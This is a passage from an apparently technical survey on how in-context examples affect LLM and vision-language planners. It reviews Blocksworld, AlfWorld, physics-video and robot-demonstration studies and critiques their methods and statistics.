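Two planning problems can have similar descriptions or similar solutions. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, compares the effects of these two kinds of similarity. In a hypothetical example, two problems start with the same pile of 100 blocks. The goal is to put block b1 on the table in one problem and block b100 in the other. The descriptions differ by one word, but if one of these blocks is at the top of the pile and the other is at the bottom, one plan is trivial and the other is very long.

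They measured the similarity of two descriptions by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both. To compare two plans, they removed the object names, which leaves a sequence of actions, and found the longest unbroken run of actions that appears in both. The similarity of plans *A* and *B* is then:

```
similarity = (length of longest shared run)² / (length of A × length of B)
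```

The similarity is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for sequences with no action in common. The earlier bowl exemplar has the sequence pick, place, pick, place. A test with three balls needs six actions and shares a run of four with the exemplar, so the similarity is 16/24, or about 0.67. The tilted-table test scores 1, even though copying the exemplar's plan fails, because the measure ignores which objects the robot moves. A high score therefore means that the exemplar supplies the number and order of the actions, but the planner may still have to work out which objects to use.

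Across 100 test problems and 400 candidate exemplars, the similarity of descriptions correlated only weakly with the similarity of plans (0.17). Comparing descriptions with a trained text-comparison model instead of counting shared words raised the correlation to 0.29.

Choosing exemplars by plan raises an obvious difficulty, since nobody has the right plan for a new problem. The researchers' method, GRASE-DC, uses the model's own first attempt in its place:

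1. Prompt the model with random exemplars and have it write a first plan for the test problem.
2. Remove the object names from this plan and score every candidate exemplar by how similar its plan is.
3. Discard candidates that score less than one standard deviation above the average, and keep all those that score more than three above it.
4. Group the remaining candidates into clusters with similar plans and take at most two from each, so that near-duplicates don't fill the prompt.
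5. Prompt the model again with the selected exemplars.

The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 problems from each of four planning domains: Blocksworld, Minigrid (moving a robot through a grid with locked doors), Tetris (sliding pieces around a board) and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane). The table gives the percentage of correct plans with 1 exemplar and with 40. For the last column, they used only the first two steps of the method and took the highest-ranked exemplars.

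| Domain | Random exemplars | Similar description | Similar to a correct plan | Similar to the model's first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 36 / 37 | 25 / 41 | 43 / 67 | 51 / 49 |
| Minigrid | 24 / 52 | 26 / 48 | 31 / 72 | 31 / 60 |
| Tetris | 1 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 12 / 47 | 2 / 15 |
| Logistics | 7 / 21 | 20 / 36 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 22 |

Exemplars within a domain all share the same format and action names, so these can't explain the differences between the columns. The model evidently uses the plans themselves. In Tetris, 40 exemplars chosen for their similarity to a correct plan raised accuracy from 6% to 47%, while 40 chosen for their similar descriptions made no difference.

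Logistics is an exception, because similar descriptions helped about as much as similar plans there. The researchers suggest that the objects in Logistics largely determine the actions. For example, the only thing to do with a plane and two airports is to fly between them. Whether a shared set of objects gives away the plan depends on the domain, and a kitchen where every fridge task begins with opening the fridge may be more like Logistics than Blocksworld.

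With the clustering steps and about 17 exemplars per problem, the full method did better still in some domains, reaching 44% accuracy in Tetris. Using a program to check the plans and retrying only the failed problems also helped. In Blocksworld, this raised one-exemplar accuracy from 36% to 52% with random exemplars, and accuracy reached 64% with plan-similar ones. So some of the gain in that version comes from having a second try.

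GRASE-DC selects exemplars without using the answer. The column for similarity to a correct plan does use it, but is included only for analysis. A benchmark that selected its exemplars by comparing them with the stored solutions would leak part of those solutions, even if no exemplar contained one of them.

### Why the number of objects is a poor guide

The Blocksworld case in the previous section, in which an exemplar with the same number of blocks misled the model, shows in detail what carries over. The test has a stack of five blocks, which from top to bottom are b3, b4, b2, b5 and b1, with b6 alone on the table. The goal is to have b5 on b4 and b3 on b5. In this domain, "unstack" takes a block off another block and "pick-up" takes it off the table. With the block names removed, the three plans are:

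```
Test problem (6 blocks): unstack, put-down, unstack, put-down, unstack,
                         put-down, unstack, stack, pick-up, stack
Exemplar A (6 blocks):   unstack, put-down, unstack, put-down, unstack,
                         put-down, pick-up, stack
Exemplar B (5 blocks):   unstack, put-down, unstack, put-down, unstack,
                         put-down, unstack, stack, pick-up, stack
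```

Exemplar A has the more similar description, and exemplar B has the more similar plan. The formula gives A a score of 36/80, or 0.45, and B a score of 1.

With exemplar A, Gemini's plan took only the top block off the stack and then treated b5 as free, although two blocks were still on it. It also used "pick-up" for b5, which was wrong because b5 was on another block. Exemplar A uses "pick-up" for its own buried block, which was on the table, so the model may have copied the action regardless of where b5 was. But it did not copy the exemplar's first six steps, which would have been correct. With exemplar B, the researchers mark the model's plan as correct.

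Exemplar B almost gives away the answer. Replacing each of its blocks with the block in the same position in the test stack makes the first eight steps correct, but the plan then picks up b1 when the goal requires b3. No other one-to-one renaming works, because the first seven steps are only possible with these replacements. Exemplar B is therefore not a full leak under the substitution test, but the planner has to correct only the last two steps.

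Exemplars can also help when they have a different number of blocks from the test problem. In a larger experiment in the same paper, exemplars had 3 to 7 blocks and test problems had 8 to 20. With one exemplar, accuracy was 8% with random selection and 25% with selection based on the model's first plan. With the best number of exemplars for each method, accuracy was 16% and 41%, respectively.

The number of objects that a plan moves matters more, and the similarity formula reflects this. If each object takes one pick and one place, an exemplar that places one object has a plan-similarity of only 0.5 to a task that places two. This is consistent with the collapse in GPT-3.5-Instruct's success when the exemplar and task were made to differ in this way.

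### Exemplars with images

Planners that take images can receive exemplars with pictures or video, but they may not use them. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested whether they do, using computer-generated videos of colliding shapes. Most of the test scenarios break the laws of physics. In one, an object's vertical speed increases when it hits a vertical wall. In another, red objects pass through other objects and everything else collides normally.

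The model receives the first frame of a test video and a multiple-choice question about what will happen. Its prompt also contains three examples from the same scenario, each with a full video, a question and the correct answer. What the model learned about real physics in training would lead it to the wrong option, so it has to get the right one from the examples.

Some models did this very well. Qwen2-VL answered more than 90% of questions correctly in nearly all of the seven unusual scenarios. Sreekumar and Boddeti then replaced the exemplar videos with frames from randomly chosen videos but kept the questions and answers. Across 13 models and seven scenarios, accuracy changed by less than one point in 86.8% of cases, so the models had been relying on the text.

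The text alone was often enough because all the questions in a scenario concern the same kind of change. If three examples state that the vertical speed increased, a model can pick the same outcome for the fourth collision without using the videos. Sreekumar and Boddeti varied the wording and shuffled the options, so a model can't simply copy a letter or a whole sentence, but it can still copy the outcome.

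In a second test, the researchers left the questions and answers out of the exemplars and kept the videos. Accuracy dropped significantly for almost all models, in some cases to near zero. This is weaker evidence than the test with swapped videos, because they put randomly chosen options in the exemplars to show the format, and the models may have treated some of these as correct answers.

A third test changed the question so that the model had to get a colour from the image. In the scenario, one object takes on the colour and shape of the object it hits. The original question named both objects, and the new version called the second one "the other object". Seven of the 13 models lost more than five points, and LLaVA-OneVision fell from 65% to 19%.

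These results make other gains from exemplars harder to interpret. When the physics was normal, LLaVA-OneVision answered 5% of the wall questions correctly without exemplars and 99% with three. Sreekumar and Boddeti take such gains as evidence that exemplars support the knowledge a model already has. But copying the outcome from the exemplars would produce the same increase, and they ran the swapped-video test only on the unusual scenarios.

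The same could happen in a robot prompt that pairs camera images with plans. If the planner can solve the next task using only the text of the example plan, a higher success rate does not show that it learned anything from the images. In *JustRUA*, a text-only demonstration was enough for GPT-6 Astra to adopt the two-handed strategy.

### Errors that look like copying

A planner that picks up the wrong one of two similar objects may have copied a detail from its exemplar or misidentified the object. He, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied misidentification in *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*. They built a robot system on Instruct2Act, used GPT-4o to recognise objects, and tested the system on VIMA-Bench. In one task, they traced about 60% of the failures to image recognition, where the model had often chosen the second-best match.

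He and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning a quick judgement from partial evidence. The prompts they print contain no solved task, despite the phrase "in-context learning" in the title, and the similar objects are in the robot's own scene. To counter the shortcut, they query the model twice. In the first query, the model names the images that are easiest to confuse and describes how they differ. In the second, it uses that description to choose the matching image and justify the choice.

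Average success over 12 tasks rose from 81.2% to 85.5% when only the placement of objects was new, and from 80.2% to 84.9% with new objects. In one task, finding an object that matches a picture of the goal, success rose from 75% to 86%. Some of the gain may come from the extra step itself, since He and colleagues don't compare it with a second query that leaves out the confusable features.

The baseline system in this study had no exemplar to copy from, but it still confused similar objects many times. Such mistakes are therefore evidence of copying only if they become more common when the exemplar is present.

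### When exemplars help a model use what it sees

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result than the studies so far, which might suggest that models take the easiest route an exemplar offers. It tests current vision-language models on photographs edited to contradict what the models expect from training. One shows a peacock with three legs. Without exemplars, a model may answer that it has two, because birds normally do.

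The tests covered five skills: counting legs, naming colours, naming shapes, judging which way an object faces and judging where one object is relative to another. They used 650 normal images and 510 that conflict with expectations. As far as possible, each set of examples mixed normal with edited images and contained every answer equally often, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common answer.

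With 16 exemplars, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on the conflicting images and 2.9 on the normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the conflicting images and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. If the exemplars had mainly taught the answer format, scores should have improved on both sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could already perform the tasks but had been answering from expectation.

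They also examined which parts of the image the models drew on. With exemplars, attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) shifted away from parts associated with "peacock" and towards the legs. Even without exemplars, accuracy rose when the researchers blocked the parts that supported the expected answer. For example, Qwen3-VL 32B improved by 14.2 points at counting legs. Blocking the same number of random parts helped less.

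The exemplars may still have hinted at the answers. Half of the images in a typical prompt contradicted expectations, which shows that the usual answer is often wrong in this test. In the counting task, the two larger models' accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points, which is consistent with the models avoiding the usual answer even when it was right. In the direction task, the answer is "up" or "down" for every conflicting image and for none of the normal ones. The exemplars included both answers, which may have made the model more likely to give them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this task tests rare orientations and can't fully separate their effect from that of expectations about particular objects.

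Exemplars also did not make up for a missing skill. On 450 images, each showing 8 to 16 simple shapes, 16 exemplars made counting more accurate for some numbers of shapes and less accurate for others. The smallest models barely responded to the content of the exemplars, and shuffling the labels hardly affected them.

Exemplars made these models use the image, whereas the models in Sreekumar and Boddeti's tests ignored it. These models were newer and had more exemplars, but the prompts were also designed very differently. In the collision videos, the answers in the exemplars often gave away the next answer. In the leg-counting prompts, the question was the same each time and the answers were balanced, so the model couldn't work out from the text alone how many legs the next animal had. The contrast suggests that what a model takes from an exemplar depends partly on whether a shortcut, such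 as ignoring the image, gives the right answer.

### Copying a surface feature and reusing a procedure

A sentence added to a film review has nothing to do with whether the review is positive, so a model that relies on it will fail when the sentence appears in a review of the opposite sentiment. But taking blocks off a stack until the right one is free works on any stack. A person who learned this procedure from one worked example and used it on a taller stack would normally get credit for learning.

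Whether a model counts as learning from the examples in its prompt depends on the definition of learning. Min and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, in which the model picks up the relation between inputs and answers from the examples, from a broader one that includes adapting to the format and the kind of input. Their models learned only in the broader sense. A planner that learned in the strict sense would pick up how the plan depends on the scene, for instance that a taller stack needs more unstacking.

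The Blocksworld results show signs of both copying and learning. Exemplars with similar plans helped even when the test problem had more blocks than any exemplar, which suggests that Gemini was reusing a procedure. But a 20-block problem can have a short solution if its goal involves only a few blocks, and Gemini might then have copied a sequence of actions unchanged.

Surface features had an effect too. With one exemplar in the prompt, accuracy was 25% when the exemplar was chosen for its similar description and 36% when it was chosen at random. Neither method selects for a useful plan, so a familiar-looking problem probably made the model more inclined to reuse a plan that didn't fit. The gap disappeared once the prompt had 40 exemplars, perhaps because they no longer all suggested the same wrong plan.

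The distinction also affects where we should expect a planner to fail. A planner that reuses procedures should cope with new layouts and objects, but fail when a task needs a procedure it hasn't been shown and can't work out. One that copies surface features can fail on a task it appeared to have mastered when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the color of a mug.

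## How far did success fall when the example came from a different task?

The most direct way to find out how much a planner depends on a similar example is to replace it with one from another task family. In the best-known experiments of this kind, which a research group at Arizona State University ran in 2023 and 2024, success fell, often to almost nothing. The experiments only partly explain why. They used GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models that much stronger ones have since replaced, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

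### Six kinds of household chore

AlfWorld is a text-only simulated household. The model gives one command at a time, such as "open fridge 1", and the simulator replies with what the robot finds. Objects stay hidden until the robot reaches them, so most episodes start with a search. There are six types of task. In Put, the robot moves an object to a stated place, and in PutTwo it moves two. In Clean, Heat and Cool, it cleans, heats or cools an object before putting it somewhere. In Examine, it looks at an object under a lamp.

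Many researchers have run LLM planners in AlfWorld with ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and giving a command. The ReAct prompt contains two exemplars, both from the same family as the test task. With PaLM, a Google model that is no longer available, ReAct's inventors reported 71% success, compared with 45% without the thoughts, and they credited the thoughts for the improvement. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested whether the exemplars' similarity to the test task mattered more than the thoughts.

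They kept the test tasks and the simulator the same and edited only the exemplars. Three of the edits kept both exemplars in the same task family as the test task. The first replaced 36 names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the test task kept the original names. The second changed where the exemplar's object had to go and made the robot search some places twice. The third had the robot go straight to the object, so the exemplar no longer showed how to search.

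The other edits changed which task families the exemplars came from. One prompt had a mismatched exemplar followed by a matched one, and another had two mismatched exemplars. A third had six exemplars, one from each family, with the matched one last.

| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matched (the usual prompt) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
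| Two matched, with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Two matched, with a new goal location and repeated searches | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 46.6% |
| Two matched, with the shortest possible plans | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 43.3% |
| One mismatched, one matched | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Two mismatched | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Six, one from each family | 32% | Prompt too long | 23.3% | 50% |

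With two mismatched examples, all four models failed almost every task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the examples, or retrieving an approximate solution from them, rather than reasoning about the task.

The collapse is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. The GPT-3.5 models each attempted 134 tasks. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 60, ten from each family. The actual number may have been 30, because every score for these two models is a multiple of 1/30, which would be unlikely with 60 tasks. With 30 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so Claude's rise from 56.6% to 60% with one mismatched example could easily be chance.

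The synonym result also has a simpler explanation than sensitivity to wording. The software that replaced the names seems to have changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" even inside other words. In the printed exemplar, "open refrigerator 1" has become "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and "potato" has become "saucepanato". A model that copied the garbled command could not open anything, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 27.6% to 1.6% is poor evidence that synonyms confuse it. GPT-3.5-Instruct did no worse with the same prompt.

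Verma and colleagues also changed the thoughts while keeping both exemplars in the right task family. One version replaced every thought with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, which contains nothing about the task. Success went from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 44.7% to 41% for GPT-3.5-Instruct and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4. Only Claude 3 Opus fell sharply, from 56.6% to 30%. The commands in the exemplars were therefore largely enough for the three GPT models. In Mikami and colleagues' shape task, by contrast, GPT-3.5 mostly failed without the reasoning trace. That trace explained which objects to move, whereas an AlfWorld instruction names the object.

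### Missing commands or misleading plans?

A mismatched example can lower success in two ways. It may lack information that the matched example supplied, such as the name of a command, or it may lead the model to follow a plan that doesn't suit the task. The first would show that the planner needs instructions for its simulator, while the second would be better evidence that it copies the example.

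The AlfWorld prompt makes the first problem likely. It tells the model to interact with a household, gives the exemplars and then states the test task. It doesn't list the commands, so the model has to learn from the exemplars that AlfWorld expects wording such as "put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1". For the prompts with two mismatched exemplars, the researchers paired the families arbitrarily. The last column of this table follows from what each chore involves:

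| Test task | Both exemplars | Necessary command that the exemplars don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | Putting an object down |
| Clean | Cool | Cleaning |
| Heat | Put | Heating |
| Cool | PutTwo | Cooling |
| Examine | Clean | Using a lamp |
| PutTwo | Heat | None |

So the model had to guess a command in five of the six task families. Tasks in AlfWorld share up to 80% of their actions, so Verma and colleagues expected mismatched exemplars to do little harm. But the actions that tasks don't share include the ones needed to complete them. For example, a model that has taken the egg to the microwave still fails if it can't produce the command for heating it.

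Other results in the same study show that the form of a command matters a lot, and that success in AlfWorld can collapse even when the exemplars match the task. With the original prompt and two matched exemplars, every Claude model scored 0%. Claude 3 Opus began to succeed only after the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra text. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success dropped to 1%, slightly lower than with two mismatched exemplars. This may be because the instruction gives "pick up apple" as a correct action, whereas the exemplars use "take".

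*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), a study of when LLM agents should give up on a task, gives a rough idea of how much a list of valid actions helps. Its prompts already contained an example, and adding the list made a difference of about 10 to 20 percentage points in AlfWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. That is substantial, but smaller than the 50 points that Claude 3 Opus lost with mismatched examples. Some newer tests of planning avoid the problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives the model at most two examples and keeps the format instructions separate from them.

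Missing commands can't explain every drop. GPT-3.5-Instruct also did badly in two follow-up tests where the exemplars showed every command it needed. In the test mentioned earlier, success fell from 52% to 9% when Put exemplars came before a PutTwo task, which only required the model to do the same thing twice. In the other, success fell from 18% to 0% when Heat exemplars came before a Put task. A Heat task already includes finding an object, picking it up and putting it somewhere, so the model only had to leave out the heating.

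These follow-up tests support the copying explanation better than the main result does, but they are small. The 134 tasks average about 22 per family, so 18% is about four successes. Verma and colleagues also don't specify which task the starting figures refer to. If 52% is the success rate on Put tasks with Put exemplars, then part of the fall to 9% is because PutTwo is harder.

The prompts that mixed matched and mismatched exemplars also contained every necessary command. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate still fell from 44.7% to 17.9% when one of its two exemplars was mismatched. Either the mismatched exemplar misled the model or it needed two good exemplars to follow the right procedure. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did no worse with the same prompt, although the paper describes the fall as general.

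Mismatched exemplars did little harm alongside a matched one. When the prompt held five mismatched exemplars and one matched, none of the three models that could take the longer prompt lost more than seven points. This suggests that mismatched exemplars are not strongly misleading in themselves. However, the matched exemplar came last, which was the best of three positions tried on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the models may have copied it because it was nearest to the test task. The result therefore doesn't show what mismatched exemplars do on their own.

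The study would have needed a zero-shot condition to show whether mismatched exemplars helped or hurt. Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6% with two mismatched exemplars, which would be a small gain if it scored 0% with none, but a large drop if it scored 40%. A full answer requires testing four conditions, with matched, mismatched, format-only and no exemplars.

Evidence from outside AlfWorld shows that exemplars can mislead a model. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant for finding faults in computer chips, whose prompt at first included sample ReAct episodes. The models often copied irrelevant details from these episodes, such as the ID numbers of old jobs, and clear instructions with no examples gave better results. The paper gives no success rates for this comparison, but the copied ID numbers suggest that the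 examples misled the models, rather than just leaving out information they needed.

*Reflecting with Two Voices* (2025) describes a case that is harder to interpret. A web-browsing agent built on Llama 3.1 70B had to book a table for two at a restaurant in Toronto. Its prompt contained two fixed exemplars that didn't match the task. It selected the correct city and number of guests, but then typed a search for Malaysian restaurants instead of pressing the reserve button. The paper attributes the error to the exemplars' pattern of moving from page to page. But this is one episode, which the paper uses to show the weakness of a rival method, and a model could make the same mistake without any exemplar.

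### The shortest plans and the best exemplars

GPT-4's results don't fully fit the idea that success depends on how similar the exemplars are to the test episodes. Its success rate rose from 23.3% to 50% when the exemplars contained the shortest possible plans, while the other three models did somewhat worse. These exemplars resembled the test episodes less than the usual ones did, because the robot still had to search for the object in the test.

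The result held up when the group tested a later version of GPT-4 for the journal version of the study. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, report 26.7% success with the usual exemplars and 53.3% with the shortest plans. When they removed the thoughts from the same matched exemplars, this version of GPT-4 reached 70%, so the thoughts were partly responsible for its low score with the usual prompt. With two mismatched exemplars it scored 3.3%, close to the earlier version's 0%. But these exemplars also contained thoughts, so the results don't show how far success would have fallen from 70% if only the task family had changed.

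The journal version tested two more models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and both scored 0% in AlfWorld with every prompt. GPT-4o, the stronger model, kept adding explanations to its commands, and the simulator couldn't read them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write software to extract the commands because the other models had received no such help. This kept the treatment consistent, but GPT-4o's 0% therefore doesn't measure how well it plans. Llama repeated incorrect commands until it ran out of steps.

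The journal version also includes some of the models' thoughts. In one episode, the robot had to put a pencil on a shelf. With two mismatched exemplars, the model found the pencil and went to the shelves, but its next thought was that there was nowhere to put it. A later thought was that no household members were available to help. The model seems to have had the right plan but not the command to carry it out. But in the printed episode with two matched exemplars, the model also went from shelf to shelf and failed, so the missing command can't fully explain the failure.

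Some of the revised numbers should be read with caution. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success with the usual prompt is now 50.7%, up from 44.7%, and the revised paper still contains the garbled synonyms. The new 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are too narrow. For a score of 50%, the paper gives a range of 40.2% to 59.8%, which would be right for 100 tasks, but with 60 tasks the range should be about 37% to 63%.

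Bhambri and colleagues extended the study to WebShop, a simulated shopping website, where the ReAct paper had reported 40% success. None of the newer models reached 10%. They suggest this may be because they drew the shopping requests at random, which may have removed a resemblance between the original requests and the exemplars. But they didn't test this by changing the exemplars, and both the models and the requests differed from the original ones.

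### Blocksworld prompts, from general to narrow

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, from the same laboratory, partly fills the gaps in the AlfWorld study. Stechly and colleagues described the four possible actions and their restrictions to the model, so it had the name of every action even when the example didn't match the task. They also included a zero-shot condition.

They also wrote a trace, which they call a progression proof, that is more general than both the general method and the single-stack trace described earlier. For each action in the exemplar, it gives the position of every block before and after the action, and the reason the action is allowed. It would work for any problem in the standard planning language PDDL, but it doesn't show how to choose the next action.

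The table shows success on 261 single-stack problems. The prompts run roughly from the most general to the narrowest.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| No exemplar, plus "let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Exemplars from any Blocksworld problem, no trace | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Exemplars with the progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
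| Exemplars with the general method | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Single-stack exemplars, no trace | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Single-stack exemplars with a trace | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

When the exemplars had no trace, it hardly mattered whether they came from the right kind of problem. GPT-4-Turbo scored about four points higher with single-stack exemplars than with general ones, GPT-4 scored three points higher, and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly lower. Differences this small could be due to chance. Success did not collapse as it did in AlfWorld, which makes it more plausible that missing commands caused much of that collapse. The comparison is only suggestive because these models did so badly without a trace that their scores had little room to fall.

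The zero-shot row also shows where exemplars may have lowered success. The clearest case is Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.0% of the problems with no exemplar and 4.6% with the progression proof. With that exemplar, the model may have mostly described the blocks, or imitated the form of a proof without checking it. GPT-4-Turbo also did slightly worse with general exemplars than with none, but the difference could be due to chance.

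In Stechly and colleagues' results, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did nearly as well with the general method as with the narrowest of these prompts, and Claude 3 Opus did considerably better with it. This contradicts their claim that only the narrowest prompt kept anything close to the full improvement. All three models could evidently use a trace written for a wider class of problems. The adjustment was fairly easy, since every block in these problems was already on the table and the models could skip the first half of the method.

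Their evidence about size is stronger. The exemplars showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems went up to 20. In the paper's graphs, success drops steeply as the required stack gets taller, whichever trace the prompt contains. The traces stop helping after what the researchers call a handful of blocks. A conventional planning program solved every problem. Each extra block adds only one more pick and placement, so the success rate of a model that had fully learned the procedure should have dropped much less. The averages in the table don't show this decline. But unless most of the test problems were small, GPT-4 could hardly have reached 59.3% without solving some stacks taller than those in its exemplars.

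Long plans also contain more chances to make a mistake, and a small error rate per step could produce the same curve. To check this, the researchers tested five models on all 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two single digits that have a single-digit answer. Every model got all of them right, yet GPT-4-Turbo failed on long expressions made of the same operations. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned the procedure from the examples. That is reasonable, but a model that gets each operation right on its own may still fail to keep track of the steps in a long expression.

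In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the names in a list, and it learned little from the exemplars beyond the form of the answer. On long lists, it was wrong about as often as when the prompt had no trace, but its answers contained the right letters in the wrong order or number.

The model did much better on a task in which a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to work out which side is up at the end. With a standard set of exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four people and stayed above 90% until there were about 30. It could already carry out the procedure without learning it from these short examples, since it got 95.7% right with no exemplars when the prompt told it to think step by step, compared with 98.9% with them.

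### When repeating the exemplar's plan was enough

A simpler way to detect copying is to include some tests that a planner can pass by copying and others that it can't. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) did this with a Blocksworld benchmark. Each prompt contained the rules and a solved example. In some cases, the test problem had the same blocks in the same places and effectively the same goal, reworded, so copying the example's plan gave a correct answer.

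| What the test required | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plan, with the goals listed in another order | 76.6% | 77.8% | 21% |
| The same plan, with a less detailed goal | 67.8% | 77.8% | 9% |
| The same plan, with a more detailed goal | 20.3% | 60.5% | 5% |
| Only the first part of the same plan | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| A new plan | 1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, succeeded more than ten times as often when it could repeat the example plan as when it had to write a new one. On a benchmark split evenly between the two cases, it would have scored 42%, far below its success rate in the first case and far above its rate in the second.

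Even copying was unreliable when the test problem looked less like the example. The example's plan was correct for both kinds of problem, but GPT-3 repeated it for 67.8% of those with a less detailed goal and only 20.3% of those with a more detailed one.

In the fourth row, the model had to copy only the start of the plan. In one printed example, the exemplar's plan is to unstack a block, put it down, pick up another and stack it. The test goal was for the robot to be holding the first block, so the right answer was the first step alone. GPT-3 produced all four actions again, with some of the block names changed. The three extra steps suggest that the exemplar's length misled the model, even though the exemplar contained the full answer. The plan would have failed without those steps too, because its first step took the blue block off the red one when the blue block was on the orange one.

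In another case, GPT-3 copied the form of a plan without its logic. The exemplar builds a tall stack from the bottom up by alternating between picking up a block and stacking it. GPT-3 kept the alternation for a new stack but took the blocks in the order the goal listed them. Its plan put red on blue, and the next step was to pick up blue, even though red was now on top. The exemplar's plan doesn't follow the order of its goals, so it contained evidence against this shortcut.

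GPT-3 occasionally did more than substitute names. In one of the few new problems it solved, the correct plan used the same four actions in the same order as the exemplar's. But the exemplar put the second block on top of the one it removed first, while the test required a third block as the base. No consistent replacement of names turns the exemplar's plan into the correct one, and GPT-3 correctly took the last block name in its plan from the goal.

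Valmeekam and colleagues also retested InstructGPT on the new problems it had solved, using a different exemplar. They report, without giving a figure, that accuracy "dropped drastically", and they take this as a sign of pattern matching. But InstructGPT had solved only 41 of the 600 problems, and if some of those successes were lucky, accuracy would have dropped after almost any change to the prompt. A fair test would also include problems that the model had failed with the first exemplar, since a new exemplar might help with some of them.

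### Is it a fault to learn from a similar example?

Many people who build LLM agents would not be troubled by these results. They choose similar examples on purpose, so to them an agent that does better with relevant experience is working as intended. The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), for example, records its own successful episodes. When it gets a new goal, software finds the most similar episodes and adds them to the prompt. The prompt describes them as plans that achieved similar goals and also lists the available actions.

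People benefit from examples too. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 volunteers through an example Blocksworld problem and its solution, then gave them a problem to solve. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and nobody would normally say they had only retrieved it. But none of the volunteers got an unhelpful example, so the study can't show whether people depend on a good one less than the models did.

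One of the Arizona State group's objections is that if a planner needs exemplars from the right task family, someone has to write them for every family it might encounter. That is easy for the six families in AlfWorld but not for a robot that has to do whatever its owner asks. The group also objects to the conclusion researchers drew from ReAct's scores, that written thoughts had made the models better at reasoning.

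The dispute has continued. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (2026) cites the group's work on both AlfWorld and Blocksworld for the view that models can't learn procedures from exemplars. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, a 2025 conference paper, however, improves on Algorithm-of-Thoughts, whose exemplars demonstrate how to search for a solution, and reports better results than people achieve on planning benchmarks. The low scores in Blocksworld were therefore partly a result of the prompts, but high scores with better exemplars don't show how similar the exemplars have to be to the test.

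The AlfWorld and Blocksworld studies also share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati, and much of their method, so neither independently confirms the other. The two sides can accept most of the same numbers. Claude 3 Opus's 56.6% in AlfWorld is a fair measure of how often it could do a chore after seeing two similar ones, but its 6.6% is a less fair measure of how it handled unfamiliar chores, because for most of them the prompt didn't include the command it needed to finish.

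## Do the robot agents of 2026 still gain from seeing the test task done once?

Robot agents often still gain from seeing the test task done once, but not reliably. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups tested GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks with and without a demonstration in the prompt. On a real robot, one demonstration raised its success rate from 40% to 80%. In a much larger simulated test, a written demonstration lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 12.9%.

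Unlike the AlfWorld experiments, these tests compare giving the model a demonstration, nearly always of the test task in another layout, with giving it none. The results therefore show how much a matched demonstration adds, but not what a mismatched one would do. The prompts also define the commands the model can give, so it doesn't have to learn their names from an example, as it had to in AlfWorld.

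### When the model lacked a workable approach

Sharma and colleagues ran their demonstration test on five of RoboARCade's 22 tasks, chosen from those that GPT-6 Astra had already fully solved at least once. The model attempted each task ten times without a demonstration and ten times after reading one of its own successful episodes, including the images and commands. The researchers stated in the prompt that the new attempt was in a new scene.

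The mean score rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, but this score gives partial credit for subtasks. The number of complete solutions rose from 19 to 32 out of 50:

| Task | Solved without a demonstration | Solved with one | Ran out of time or steps without | Ran out with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a beam | 5/10 | 8/10 | 2 | 1 |
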